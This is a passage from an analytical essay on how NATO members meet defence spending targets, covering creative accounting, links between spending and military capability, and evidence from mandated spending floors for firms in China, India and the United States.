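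Auditors also have little to check this spending against. In *NATO’s spending pledge is no invitation for creative accounting* (2025), the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, criticises the Hague declaration for lacking definitions, an annex of eligible categories, an oversight mechanism and reporting standards. The paper's three contributors expected few finance ministries to resist creative accounting. ISDP describes the 5% target as the sum of a measured quantity and an unmeasured one.

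Writing a definition would be difficult even if every government acted in good faith. Marks and Arnold (2026) of the Royal United Services Institute point out in *Sustainability for Resilience* that the state owns the electricity grid in some member countries, while private companies own it in others. If only public money counts, two countries that strengthen their grids equally will report different sums. If all private investment counts, governments will take credit for what power companies would have built anyway. Marks and Arnold suggest counting private investment only where the state directs or requires it.

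The Economist judged in 2025 that most countries would easily meet the 1.5% target, because it covers "things they were already doing". It reported that Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany want to bring passenger trains back to the line from Antwerp to the Ruhr and count the cost towards the target. Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, has raised the possibility of counting port upgrades in Genoa and La Spezia, and her deputy transport minister, Edoardo Rixi, has suggested counting the expansion of Italy's railways.

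In a report that Defense News covered in July 2025, the Italian investment bank Equita said governments can raise their defence spending figures without a larger deficit or new projects by moving parts of existing infrastructure budgets into defence-related categories. It named Italy, France and Germany as countries that had signalled they would use the 1.5% for national infrastructure.

A policy primer by NAADSN (2025), a Canadian network of researchers on North American and Arctic defence, recommends using NATO's civil preparedness requirements to justify shifting infrastructure spending into the 1.5% category. It calculates that 1.5% of Canada's GDP is about C$34 billion a year, and notes that spending this amount every year for ten years would close the infrastructure gap of Canada's First Nations, as estimated by the Assembly of First Nations. Better roads and water supplies in the Arctic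 might well help the armed forces too. But a government that follows this advice starts with the spending and then looks for a requirement it meets.

Britain seems to have set its total before deciding what would go into it. In a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Autumn Budget 2025* (2025), Lord Craig of Radley recalled that in June 2025 the prime minister had said he expected defence and security spending to reach 4.1% of GDP by 2027. In April 2026, an MP asked when the government would determine which spending counts towards the 1.5%. In a written answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis replied that NATO had already agreed the definition, quoted the summit's list, and said officials were "working through proposals". That June, according to Parallel Parliament, Jarvis was asked what new resilience capabilities the government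 planned in order to reach 1.5% by 2027, and he referred the MP to the same list. If that list is the definition, almost any public works project can meet it, because the list begins with "inter alia" and is therefore open-ended.

Infrastructure operators have noticed the risk. In Eurelectric's *Joint Critical Infrastructure Statement on NATO Resilience* (2026), published a week after the Ankara summit, European associations of electricity, water and telecoms providers and of hospitals welcomed the 1.5% commitment and added that the investment "cannot become an accounting exercise". They have an interest in larger budgets for their sectors, but they would also be among the first to know if the new money failed to arrive.

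### The bridge to Sicily

For decades, Italian governments have wanted a bridge across the Strait of Messina, between Sicily and the mainland. As currently designed, it would be 3.6 km long, the longest suspension bridge in the world, and would cost €13.5 billion. Silvio Berlusconi, who championed it as prime minister, never found the money.

The 1.5% guideline gave the project a new purpose. In documents sent to Brussels, the government presented the bridge as a corridor for moving troops and equipment quickly to NATO's southern flank, according to Equita. The bank estimated that spending on it would peak at about €4 billion a year, or 0.2% of GDP. The bridge could therefore have met more than a tenth of Italy's resilience guideline for several years. Equita called this "opportunistic accounting" and said it could spare the government unpopular increases in core defence spending.

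An interministerial committee approved the project in early August 2025 and noted its military relevance. The infrastructure minister, Matteo Salvini, said it was obvious that the bridge could have both civilian and military uses, and left the finance and defence ministers to decide what to count. Whitaker then told Bloomberg that Washington would not approve of "creative accounting" by European allies to reach the target.

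Italy backed away from counting the bridge. Landolfi reports in *Financing the Strait Bridge* that Salvini's ministry responded that the state had already financed the bridge in full, that no defence funds were involved, and that the use of NATO resources was not on the agenda "at the moment". Counting the bridge would have raised Italy's resilience figure by billions of euros with no additional spending. Under the financing plan, some €9.3 billion was already in the infrastructure ministry's budget, €3.9 billion was to come from a national fund for poorer regions, and the company that will run the bridge was to provide the other €370 million.

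No NATO rule stopped Italy from counting the bridge, although the failure of this most blatant attempt is sometimes cited as proof that the system works. It failed because an ambassador gave an interview about a bridge that was already famous, and his government happened to care. A breakwater in Genoa or a regional railway is much less likely to attract Bloomberg's attention. Italy's coast guard and tax police at least had to fit a definition, while the only check on the bridge was public embarrassment. Alessandro Marrone of the Italian think tank IAI had expected NATO not to make a fuss about creative accounting, because he assumed that Italy and other governments had already discussed their plans with the alliance.

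### What the seven baseline requirements could change

In September 2026, NATO published its baseline requirements for resilience. NATO's leaders had agreed on the first version in Warsaw in 2016, and governments had used it for a decade without showing it to the public. Pringle (2026), in *Amid worldwide doomsday prepping, NATO publicly shared its resilience requirements*, describes the contents of the updated version. Governments should be able to:

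- keep governing in a crisis, with a physically protected crisis centre
- maintain energy supplies
- manage large movements of people, including a "mass influx"
- sustain food and water supplies through a long crisis
- cope with mass casualties and health emergencies, with a database of civil and military medical capacity and stocks of blood and medicines
- keep civilian communications working
- keep transport running

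These are close to capability targets. They don't define what a country may count, but NATO's *Prepare, protect, prevail* (2026), which announced their publication, mentions the 1.5% and civil preparedness together, so it would be natural to connect the two. A citizen or a journalist can now ask which requirement a given project serves. That is easy to answer for a stock of blood but takes some argument for a passenger railway.

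Marks and Arnold proposed a stricter link before the publication. An investment would count only if it measurably added to at least one of the requirements, supported the country's role in NATO's defence plans, and used either public money or private money that the state had directed or required. They also proposed that each government submit a national resilience plan for NATO to assess, as NATO already does with military plans.

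This test would exclude projects with no plausible use in a crisis, but a project can pass it even if it would have gone ahead anyway. A railway that a government decided to build in 2019 may measurably strengthen the country's transport in a crisis, and it would then count in full although the guideline had nothing to do with the decision. NAADSN's primer recommends using the same seven requirements to justify shifting existing infrastructure spending, which shows how easily a list of good purposes can help with relabelling.

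The other weakness is that governments largely assess themselves. NATO says allies can use the requirements to measure their own preparedness. The Brussels Times' *NATO sets out resilience plan to safeguard crucial services during crises* (2026) describes the published document as guidance for governments. By December, according to The Brussels Times, NATO was also presenting it as a reference point for partner countries. A text that suits countries outside the alliance is unlikely to work as a strict accounting rule for its members. It could still change what governments buy if voters or parliaments use it to ask, for example, why a hospital has no stock of blood.

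### Roads that carry tanks

Some of the civilian projects on these lists have a plausible military use. Marks and Arnold expect that in a war with Russia, troops, equipment and energy would move from west to east and from south to north, much of it over civilian railways, roads, ports and grids. They include Czechia among the states that other allies' forces would have to cross. The Czech roads that NATO apparently wouldn't count as core defence spending might therefore be useful to the alliance, and Czechia could try to count them towards the 1.5% instead.

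Ukraine has shown how much an army depends on civilian systems. The Atlantic Council's contributors argue that a brigade can't deploy over bridges that are too weak for its vehicles, and that command networks fail if attackers disable the civilian grid. They would count only the part of a project that serves defence, such as the cost of strengthening a railway to carry armoured vehicles, but not the entire cost of a new high-speed line. If replacing an old road bridge costs €50 million, and building it to carry tanks raises the cost to €60 million, a government would count €10 million under this rule. Under the looser practice that the Economist describes, it might count all €60 million for the same military gain.

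Governments often plan grids, ports and railways without checking them against NATO's assumptions about reinforcement routes and timing, which Marks and Arnold call a strategic gap. If the 1.5% guideline led transport ministries to ask the army which bridges it needs, it could improve protection without raising total spending, so spending figures would not show the benefit.

Some members have also built resilience that is clearly not relabelled spending. GPPi's *Strengthening Resilience Across NATO* (2026), a study by a Berlin policy institute, cites Sweden's revival of Total Defence, its system for preparing the whole society for war, the Baltic Defence Line, which Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are building together, and Estonia's Data Embassy, a store of government data on servers abroad. At Ankara, the Estonian prime minister, Kristen Michal, said that his country was already investing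 1.5% of GDP in defence-related projects on top of 5.4% in core defence. These programmes offer real protection, but Sweden and the three Baltic states began them before NATO agreed on the 1.5% guideline in June 2025, so it can't have prompted them.

Core defence spending included a great deal of new money. The European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026) puts the defence spending of the 27 EU members at €418 billion in 2025, 20% more than in 2024. The three downward revisions hardly affect that total. Some of the largest increases came from countries that had already passed 2% and had no need to pad their figures to reach it. From 2024 to 2025, Lithuania's spending rose from 3.07% to 4.00% of GDP, with 86% of the increase going to equipment, and Denmark's rose from 2.29% to 3.34%. The doubtful items are concentrated among the members that reported a little over 2%, where a few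 tenths of a percentage point decided whether they had met the target.

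## Whether more defence spending produced more military capability

European governments have spent much more on defence since 2022, but extra spending can add very little capability. It is hard to check whether their forces have become stronger, because NATO publishes its members' spending but classifies most of what it knows about their forces' capabilities. Outsiders have to rely on partial measures, such as how many troops a country can send abroad, how many ships it has and what it pays for a howitzer.

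### Spending and usable forces three years later

*Clearing the Air on Transatlantic Burden-Sharing, Part III* (Becker 2017) used data for 2006–2014 to compare countries' spending with their deployable and sustainable forces three years later. Deployable forces can be sent on an operation abroad, and sustainable forces can be kept there by replacing tired units with fresh ones. The study used a three-year gap because soldiers deploy with equipment from earlier budgets.

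When a country spent one more percentage point of GDP on defence, the deployable share of its forces was 0.19 points higher three years later and the sustainable share was 0.59 points higher. Spending one more percentage point of the defence budget on equipment was associated with increases of 0.28 points in the deployable share and 0.38 points in the sustainable share. Becker concludes that NATO's two guidelines, 2% of GDP and 20% of the defence budget on equipment, are "powerful predictors" of future capability.

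The table that contains these figures labels them pairwise correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two things move together. They make more sense that way than as percentage-point effects, because 0.19 points in a force of 100,000 is only 190 soldiers for a whole extra point of GDP. A correlation of 0.19 is weak and one of 0.59 is fairly strong. Becker's charts also show that past defence spending explains 6% of the variation in deployability, and past equipment spending explains 38% of the variation in sustainability. That 38% doesn't fit a correlation of 0.38, which would explain only 14%, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. The link is positive, but at least for deployability it is hardly the remarkably tight one that Becker described in 2024.

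A pairwise correlation also cannot rule out a common cause. Becker found that allies who want the United States at the centre of European security invest more and take a larger part in operations. That attitude could produce both the bigger budgets and the more usable forces. The measures are shares of the total force, so they can rise when the force shrinks. If an army of 100,000 has 30,000 deployable soldiers and dismisses 25,000 of the others, its deployable share rises from 30% to 40% without a single extra usable soldier. The saving on salaries also raises the share of the budget that goes to equipment. Several European countries ended conscription in those years, so some of the correlation may come from armies getting smaller.

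The data also end in 2014, the year of the Wales pledge, so they can't show whether the link has weakened since, as Goodhart's law would predict.

Becker also finds that when unemployment rises, governments shift defence money from equipment to personnel, which creates jobs directly. They do the same when the European Union puts them under its excessive deficit procedure. In a recession, then, a country's defence percentage may rise while more of the money goes on salaries.

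### Why Greece scores 0.2 and France 1.0

*Improving the quality of European defence spending* (Centrone and Fernandes, 2024), a study by the European Parliament's research service, tries to measure directly how well governments turn defence money into results. It relies on calculations by two Romanian economists, Dan Lupu and Elena-Daniela Viorică, who used data envelopment analysis. This method finds the countries whose results no other country, or mixture of countries, can beat for the same money. These countries form a frontier, and the method scores every other country by how close it comes to that frontier.

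Suppose country A spends €200 per inhabitant and has 50 soldiers abroad per million inhabitants, B spends €400 and has 150, and C spends €600 and has 100. An even mixture of A and B would spend €300 and have 100 soldiers abroad. C could therefore have achieved its result for half the money, so the method gives it a score of 0.5 and counts the other half of its budget as waste.

Lupu and Viorică applied this method to 25 EU members for 2005–2022, with defence spending per head as the input and deployed troops per million inhabitants as the result. The average score was 0.51, which implies waste of €45.3 billion a year. They also tried other measures of the result, and in some versions the input was equipment spending instead of the whole defence budget.

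| Result measured | France | Greece | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed troops | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Defence research and development spending | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| A think tank's index of defence contributions | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Jobs and sales in the defence industry | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Stock of land weapons | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Stock of aircraft | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Stock of warships | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
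| Deployed troops, with the US and UK added | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Greece looks inefficient when military output is measured by troops deployed abroad, and perfectly efficient when it is measured by tanks and artillery. It keeps its army at home largely because of its disputes with Turkey. Finland scores even lower on deployed troops, at 0.18, although it has spent decades preparing to defend its own territory against Russia. The average score for deployed troops fell from 0.53 in 2017–2021 to 0.41 in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine. A government that responded to the invasion by buying air defence for its own cities would have looked less efficient on this measure.

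France's perfect score depends on which countries it is compared with. France had about 12,000 troops deployed and the United States had more than 330,000, so adding the United States to the comparison cuts France's score by two thirds.

The equipment version is stranger because the result it measures, research spending, is itself an input. Slovenia gets a perfect score because it spent the least on equipment of the 24 countries compared, and this form of the method always gives the lowest spender a perfect score. It does the same for the country with the largest result. When Lupu and Viorică compare the EU, treated as one country, with the United States alone, the EU spends less and the United States has the larger result, so both automatically score 1.0. Centrone and Fernandes nevertheless cite the comparison as a sign that a single European procurement system would be as efficient as the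 American one.

The study found no correlation between a country's level of spending and its efficiency from 2014 to 2022. If the efficiency scores were sound, this would mildly support a spending floor, since it would mean bigger budgets didn't go with more waste. The study's price figures are better evidence. The unit price of the same German armoured howitzer has varied from €4.5 million to €23.5 million, so €470 million could buy 104 howitzers or only 20. Some of the difference comes from spare parts and training included in the contracts, but buyers who ordered more units paid less for each. EU members also operate up to 17 types of main battle tank, against one in the United States, and each type needs its own spare parts and training.

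Joint purchases would help, but in 2022 only about 18% of the EU's equipment spending went through collaboration between European countries. The European Defence Agency's *2024 CARD report* (2024), a review of members' defence plans, welcomes the large increases in spending but warns that national efforts will not be enough without more cooperation. A spending floor does not encourage cooperation, since a country that pays €23.5 million for a howitzer gets about five times as much credit towards its percentage as one that pays €4.5 million.

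### More money, fewer ships

Between 2009 and 2019, the navies of NATO's European members and Canada shrank while their defence budgets began to recover. Across the 22 of these allies with a coast, the total tonnage of warships, support vessels and armed coast guards was on average about 18% lower after 2014 than before, allowing for factors such as each country's economic size, trade and the threat from Russia. Allied tonnage also fell relative to that of countries outside NATO, including other allies of the United States.

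One explanation is that governments under pressure to spend more cut back where they were most confident of American help. The United States can hardly threaten to leave the Atlantic shipping lanes unprotected, since its own trade with Europe depends on them. A government can therefore let its fleet shrink and spend the money on something with more domestic benefit. This would not affect whether it met the 2% guideline or the 20% guideline for equipment, because a fighter jet counts as much as a frigate of the same price.

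The timing makes it doubtful that the pledge caused the decline. Ships take years to design and build, so the fleets of 2015–2019 mostly reflected orders and cancellations from before the Wales summit, when governments were still saving money after the financial crisis. Russia's annexation of Crimea also gave governments a good reason to prioritise armies over navies, and the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the pledge. Tonnage is also a crude measure. In 2019, one 27,500-tonne supply ship increased the Norwegian navy's total by about 40%.

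Still, a rising total didn't guarantee that every important capability would grow. Germany's €100 billion special fund, announced days after the 2022 invasion, assigned about 41% to air forces and less than 11% to the navy. That division may be sensible, but nobody can judge it from the share of GDP that Germany spends on defence.

### A poor measure and a useful signal

Techau (2015), in *The Politics of 2 Percent*, defended NATO's 2% guideline but agreed with most of the criticism of it. He called it "barely useful" for measuring an increase in military capability. It doesn't show whether a country's forces are ready or whether its government would risk using them. Techau could find no convincing reason for choosing 2% over 1.5% or 3%. The closest was a NATO official's repeated claim that 2% would, almost by coincidence, raise enough money to fill the gaps the alliance had identified.

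Techau defended the guideline as a signal of political will that anyone can understand. Americans who wanted to keep troops in Europe needed it to persuade Congress that Europeans were doing their part. He thought it mattered how governments responded when they fell short. Britain relabelled parts of its budget to stay above 2%, which suggests that it took the signal seriously but also that the signal can be faked.

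He thought it highly unrealistic that all 28 members would ever reach 2%. By 2026 the alliance had grown and nearly all its members had reached 2%, so he underestimated the effect of either the target or, more likely, the threat from Russia. He did write that threats people "can see and feel" would sway voters more than pledges.

Techau argued that only increases by the six largest spenders after the United States (Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Canada) would matter much for capability. By that reasoning, Albania's fall below 2% matters for the credibility of NATO's figures but hardly at all for the alliance's defence. But he also quoted Ian Anthony of SIPRI, who warned that doubling Germany's budget from €37 billion to €74 billion would result in "inefficiency and waste". Germany has since made an increase of roughly that size, and no public measure shows whether Anthony was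 right.

### How NATO decides what each member must be able to do

NATO does have a better measure than the percentage. Its defence planning process, as NATO describes it, takes four years and has five steps:

1. The allies agree on political guidance, including how many operations of what size the alliance should be able to conduct.
2. NATO's two strategic commands work out the forces this requires and put them into a single list, the minimum capability requirements.
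3. The commands and NATO's civilian staff divide the list among the members as capability targets. Each package should be a fair share and a "reasonable challenge".
4. NATO helps members to meet their targets, for example by organising joint projects.
5. Twice in each cycle, NATO staff review every member's plans, forces and finances, and the alliance's commanders judge how any gaps would affect their missions.

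The third step uses an unusual voting rule called "consensus minus one", under which a country cannot veto its own package of capability targets if all the other allies agree on it. The Wales pledge, by contrast, needed every ally's agreement. The same rule applies when the allies examine each other's progress. Defence ministers then commit to including the targets in their national plans. Lapsley and Vandier, two senior officials who helped to run the process, acknowledge in *Why NATO's Defence Planning Process will transform the Alliance* (2025) that NATO can't force any member to raise taxes, spend on defence or conscript its citizens. The targets are therefore harder to weaken than the spending pledge, but no easier to enforce.

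The current targets also fit NATO's war plans more closely than earlier ones did. For thirty years, according to Lapsley and Vandier, the planning process called for heavy forces to defend NATO territory, while actual operations, such as those outside Europe, needed light forces that could travel. Both demands had shaped the armies of 2025. Deployability, the measure used in Becker's correlations and the European Parliament's study, suits such operations better than territorial defence. In June 2025, defence ministers adopted targets based on the 2023 defence plans. NATO lists air and missile defence, long-range weapons, logistics and large land formations as the top priorities.

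### What secrecy does to accountability

Very little of this reaches the public. According to MIA's *NATO to greatly expand defense capabilities, says Rutte*, the national targets of 2025 were top secret. The risk of revealing weak points justifies some of the secrecy, but Techau also attributes it to members' fear of being shamed in public. In 2011 NATO developed 13 measures, including deployability, sustainability, and contributions to operations and to the command structure. It has used them every year since, in classified reports. NATO sources told him that the reports put real pressure on laggards behind closed doors. Members would not let NATO publish them, though they tolerated public shaming by the crude measure.

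Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway had published their own output figures by 2017, according to Becker, so secrecy is partly a choice. If a government spends 2.3% of GDP on defence but secretly has none of the air-defence batteries that NATO asked of it, its parliament and voters see only that it exceeds the spending guideline. Other defence ministers know about the shortfall, but they have shortfalls of their own and little reason to expose anyone else's.

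Spain has the opposite problem. Bolouri, Lohse and Qari (2026) calculate in *Can Europe Deliver NATO's Five Percent?* that it would have to increase its 2024 military spending as a share of GDP by 249% to reach 5%, though the real gap is smaller because they count the whole 5% as military spending. Spain insists that about 2.1% is enough, and a letter from NATO allowed it to "determine its own path" to its capability targets, according to Newswav's *NATO's 1.5%*. In principle, this is what critics of input targets want: a country answers for what its forces can do and decides for itself how much to spend. But because the targets are secret, Spanish voters cannot tell whether their government has found a cheaper way to meet them or wants to spend less. Governments could publish more of a capability target for AI resilience, such as restoring hospital systems within a set time, though a detailed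 list of failures would also help attackers.

### From a budget to a brigade

Defence spending takes years to produce forces, and the delay depends on what a government buys. Becker's correlations use a lag of three years. NATO's planners count up to six years as the short term and up to 19 years as the medium term. Centrone and Fernandes report that defence research can take up to 20 years to produce something a defence ministry can use. They also report that several European armed forces cannot recruit and keep the people they need, so a government could fund an armoured brigade in one budget and get the vehicles without the crews to operate them.

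Factory capacity can be another bottleneck. Arms companies were reluctant to expand production because they didn't know whether orders would last. This is an argument for a spending floor, separate from preventing free-riding. If manufacturers believe that governments will spend at least 3.5% of GDP every year, they have a reason to build another production line. A one-off surge in spending gives them much less reason to do so, and may mostly raise prices.

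The new money has to fill a large gap. Lapsley and Vandier report that allies had declared more than half a million personnel at high readiness for NATO's plans, but the alliance still wanted about a third more frontline capability, with more of it ready to fight an equally strong opponent. It also needed larger stocks of ammunition, spare parts and fuel, and the trucks and railway wagons to move them. Lapsley and Vandier expected this to push most members' requirements beyond 3% of GDP, so the 3.5% guideline has a firmer basis in military planning than the 2% one had. Outsiders can't say how firm that basis is, because the calculation rests on the secret targets. Szymański expects political and financial difficulties to delay the spending in many countries.

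European budgets grew fastest between 2022 and 2025. If Becker's three-year lag is about right, the forces this money paid for should appear between 2025 and 2028, with ships and new aircraft arriving later. The allies will review the 5% commitment in 2029, when they will have had time to see what 2026 spending bought, but not what later spending bought.

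## Natural experiments on firms that must spend a fixed share

Researchers can rarely tell from NATO's figures what an ally would have spent without a target, because every ally has the same one. Laws for firms are often more useful because many apply only above a threshold, and firms just above and just below it are otherwise much alike. Economists call this a natural experiment, and with data on thousands of firms they can see which costs changed when the rule took effect.

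One method relies on bunching, like that of NATO members just above 2%. Suppose a tax break starts when research reaches 3% of a firm's sales. Firms that spend 0.5% or 8% are too far from the line to react, so researchers fit a smooth curve through them to estimate how many firms would be close to 3% without the tax break. If the curve predicts 100 firms between 2% and 3% but there are only 60, about 40 have moved up and should appear just above the line. Researchers use this shift to estimate the rise in reported spending. To check whether the rise is real, they look at the firms' other costs. If office expenses drop suddenly at 3%, firms have probably relabeled some of them as research.

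### China's tax cut for research

From 2008, most Chinese firms paid 25% tax on their profits, but firms that qualified as high-tech under the InnoCom programme paid 15%. To qualify, a firm had to spend a minimum share of its sales on research and development (R&D): 6% if it sold less than 50 million yuan a year, 4% up to 200 million and 3% above that. It also had to employ enough graduates, sell high-tech products and pass an audit. The programme was voluntary, so it rewarded firms for reaching a threshold and did not impose a compulsory floor. Still, a firm that wanted the tax cut could either spend more on R&D or relabel other spending as R&D, the same choice a ministry would face under a spending floor.

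*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses tax records for about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. To qualify for a tax cut, firms had to report R&D spending above a set share of sales. Small firms bunched at their 6% threshold, medium ones at 4% and large ones at 3%, and no group bunched at another group's threshold. Large foreign-owned firms did not bunch before 2008, when they already had low tax rates, but they bunched at 3% after a reform ended those rates. Among firms close enough to their threshold to respond, the programme raised average reported R&D in 2011 by about 25% for large firms, 17% for medium ones and 10% for small ones.

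Chinese accounts list R&D under administrative expenses, next to office salaries and business travel, so a firm can relabel a cost within the same heading. At the threshold, large firms' other administrative expenses dropped by 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they had to report. Chen and colleagues found no similar change in sales or in costs outside the administrative heading. The drop alone doesn't measure relabelling, because firms chose whether to take part. The researchers therefore modelled how firms choose between doing more research, relabelling and not taking part, and fitted the model to the large firms, which do over 80% of the R&D.

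"Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China" estimates that other expenses relabelled as R&D account for 24.2% of the R&D that participating firms reported. The relabelled share of the increase in reported R&D is much larger. A firm with sales of 1 billion yuan must report 30 million of R&D. If 24.2% of that is relabelled, the firm really spends 22.7 million. If the programme raised its real R&D by 16.4%, the median in the model, it would have spent about 19.5 million without the programme. Its reported R&D has then risen by 10.5 million, of which 3.2 million is new research and 7.3 million, or about 70%, is relabelled. This calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median.

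Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling real R&D raises a firm's productivity by 9%, and that the programme raised productivity by 0.8% on average among firms near the threshold, including those that stayed out. They also found that a bigger tax cut would increase both real research and the relabelled share. If nobody relabelled, an ordinary tax credit, which any firm can claim, would have been a cheaper way to increase research. With relabelling at 24%, the credit would cost the government about 65% more in lost tax than the programme for the same real increase, because auditors would have to watch far more firms.

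The weakest step is the interpretation of the drop in administrative expenses. Some firms may have actually moved money from administration to research, or begun to record research they had previously overlooked. Chen and colleagues reran the model assuming that a quarter of the drop was genuine, and the main results barely changed, but nobody knows the true fraction.

### India's 2% for good causes

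India was the first country to set a minimum for companies' spending on social causes. Since the financial year ending in March 2015, some firms have had to spend at least 2% of their average profit over three years on corporate social responsibility, or explain why they did not. The rule covers firms with net profits above 50 million rupees (about $770,000 at the time) or with very high sales or net worth. The broad list of eligible causes includes education, health, the environment and the arts. Ordinary business costs and employee benefits don't count.

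Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, compared firms covered by the law with firms that were not, before and after it took effect. The probability that a covered firm reported any social spending rose by about 33 percentage points relative to the others. But most firms did not have to disclose such spending before 2015, and Dharmapala and Khanna count missing figures as zero, so some of the rise may come from firms that began to report donations they were already making.

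The 100 largest firms had to disclose their spending a year earlier, and 55 of them provide usable figures for both years.

| Spending in the year before the law | Firms | Share of profit, before and after | Total, billion rupees, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 45 | 0.8% to 1.5% | 14.1 to 22.6 |
| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7% to 2.2% | 16.4 to 13.0 |

Firms below the 2% floor added 8.5 billion rupees, but the ten that had been giving more cut 3.4 billion, which cancelled 40% of the increase. After the law, many more firms gave almost exactly 2%, some by raising their giving to that level and others by cutting it.

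Ten firms are very few, and there were no large firms outside the law to compare them with. Unusually high spenders often fall back towards the average anyway, but that would not explain why firms that began between 1% and 2% moved up, away from the average of about 1%. Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), using more data, also found in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* that firms that had spent voluntarily cut back once the law covered them. Columbia Business School, citing an earlier version of the study, puts the fall at 67%.

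One explanation is that giving had been a way to stand out. A company that spent 4% when its rivals spent nothing looked generous, but when everybody has to spend 2%, it might need to spend 8% to look as generous. Columbia Business School quotes an Indian executive who said that charity used to build the firm's reputation and "now it's just about legal compliance". The 2% figure in the law may also have given boards a respectable level to stop at.

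Firms seem to have paid for some of the new social spending out of their publicity budgets. Dharmapala and Khanna found that covered firms became less likely to advertise at all, though the estimate for smaller firms is not statistically significant. Rajgopal and Tantri found that firms that had given voluntarily before the mandate spent more on advertising after it. Both results can be right, because a firm new to charity can gain goodwill through donations and save on advertisements, while a long-time donor that no longer stands out has to gain goodwill some other way. Neither response is relabelling, since the charities do receive the money, but a firm that cuts its advertising gives up less money overall than its report suggests.

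Share prices offer a test that isn't possible for governments. In August 2010, when the press reported that the 2% spending would be compulsory, shares in firms just above the profit threshold lost 2.6–3.3% relative to shares in firms just below it. They should have lost almost nothing if investors had expected firms to meet the rule by relabelling existing spending. The fall was concentrated among firms that did not advertise, and so could not offset the cost by cutting their publicity budget. The estimates only just approach statistical significance, because share prices move for many other reasons.

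A firm that misses 2% faces no fine if it explains why. In the first year, about a third of the largest firms reached 2%, and nearly all the others gave explanations, often that they hadn't had time to find suitable causes. Two years in, 37 of the 100 largest were still below 2%, according to Columbia Business School. *Why comply with an unenforced policy?* (2020) nevertheless credits the law with a significant rise in spending, which it attributes to a social norm around the 2% and to concern for reputation. Becker similarly explains why NATO members responded to their unenforced target.

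### American insurers and the 80% rule

The Affordable Care Act, the US health reform of 2010, has required health insurers since 2011 to spend at least 80% of premiums on medical claims for individual and small-employer policies, and 85% for large-employer policies. Insurers that fall short refund the difference to their customers. Congress intended the rule to lower premiums.

Suppose an insurer collects $100 in premiums and pays $70 in claims, which leaves $30 for overheads and profit. Under the rule it must refund $10 and keeps $20. If its claims rise to $80, it owes no refund and still keeps $20. It therefore has no reason to bargain with hospitals over that $10, because bargaining costs money and its customers would get any savings. It could also meet the rule by cutting the premium to $87.50, but it would keep only $17.50 unless the lower price brought in more customers.

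*Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) uses annual financial reports from 2005 to 2013 to compare insurers whose average ratio of claims to premiums in 2006–2010 was below the new minimum with insurers that already met it. In the market for individual policies, insurers below the minimum had been about 8 percentage points short on average. Their ratio rose by 7.3 points more than past trends and the other insurers' experience would predict. Claims per customer rose by about 7% on average, and by about 11% by 2013. Premiums fell by an estimated 2.5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The insurers furthest below the minimum cut premiums in the first year, but the effect faded.

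Most of the extra spending was real rather than relabelled, although it didn't do what Congress intended. The rule left room for relabelling because insurers may count spending on "quality improvement", such as programmes to keep patients from returning to hospital, as claims. But such spending was only about 1% of premiums, and Cicala and colleagues found that adjustments of this kind raised the ratio only about 2 points more at insurers that would otherwise have owed refunds.

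The increase may still have helped patients. Insurers could have covered a larger part of each bill, or they could have paid doctors and hospitals higher prices for the same care, and the data can't separate the two. Marone told the American Economic Association that such a large increase had very likely lowered what some patients paid themselves. But insurers below the minimum also seem to have cut their administrative costs by roughly an eighth, which would fit with less effort to hold prices down. Records of those costs begin only in 2010, so the cut could be part of an older trend.

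Other parts of the reform took effect at the same time, including a right for young adults to stay on their parents' policies until 26. Changes that affected all insurers equally cancel out in the comparison, but some changes may have affected the low-ratio insurers more. Enrolment gives a partial check. Even if those insurers had gained 20% more customers, near the top of the plausible range, the new customers would have had to cost 42% more than existing ones to explain the rise in claims. For group policies, the estimated rise in claims is only 2% and imprecise.

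The federal agency that runs the rule counts refunds and higher ratios as evidence of success. It estimates consumers' savings by applying the old ratios to current claims to find what premiums would be if insurers still kept their former margins. This assumes that the rule did not affect claims, but insurers complied mainly through higher claims. An alliance that measures progress by the percentage its members report could make the same mistake.

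Before 2011, 29 states had their own minimums, but most were lower than the federal one and regulators hardly enforced them. Even in states that required 75% or more for individual policies, over 40% of customers in 2010 had insurers that missed the minimum. Ratios rose as soon as federal refunds began. In India, publicity alone raised spending, but many large firms still fell short. Rules evidently work faster when firms lose money for missing them.

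### From firms to governments

The Chinese estimates support the ministry model's assumption that relabelling becomes harder as the amount grows. Chen and colleagues found that a firm could easily overstate its R&D by a little, but that larger overstatements quickly became much harder. How much a government could relabel would depend on how much it already spends on things that resemble the target. Under an AI safety floor, it could draw on its whole computing and research budgets, whereas a Chinese firm had its office expenses.

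In another respect, the Chinese figures are probably too favourable as a guide to a compulsory floor. Half to two thirds of the large firms that could have raised their R&D to the threshold stayed out, and those that took part had better research prospects and lower costs of expanding. In the model, firms with poorer prospects relabel more. A floor for every government would also cover the counterparts of the firms that stayed out, the governments with the fewest good uses for the money.

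Outside checks are also stronger for firms. China's tax office holds invoices from a firm's trading partners, so a firm can't easily invent costs, and it can lose a valuable tax cut if it fails an audit. NATO's staff can refuse to recognise spending, as Czechia found, but they rely largely on figures from the governments they are checking and can't impose a penalty. However, governments have to defend their budgets to parliaments and journalists, who may notice things a tax inspector has no reason to look for.

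A spending requirement weakens a buyer's reason to bargain, whether the buyer is a private insurer, as in the American case, or a government. An overpriced howitzer, for example, counts in full towards NATO's percentage. A floor for AI safety research could likewise weaken governments' reason to bargain over salaries and chip prices, particularly in its first years, when many governments would be competing for few specialists.

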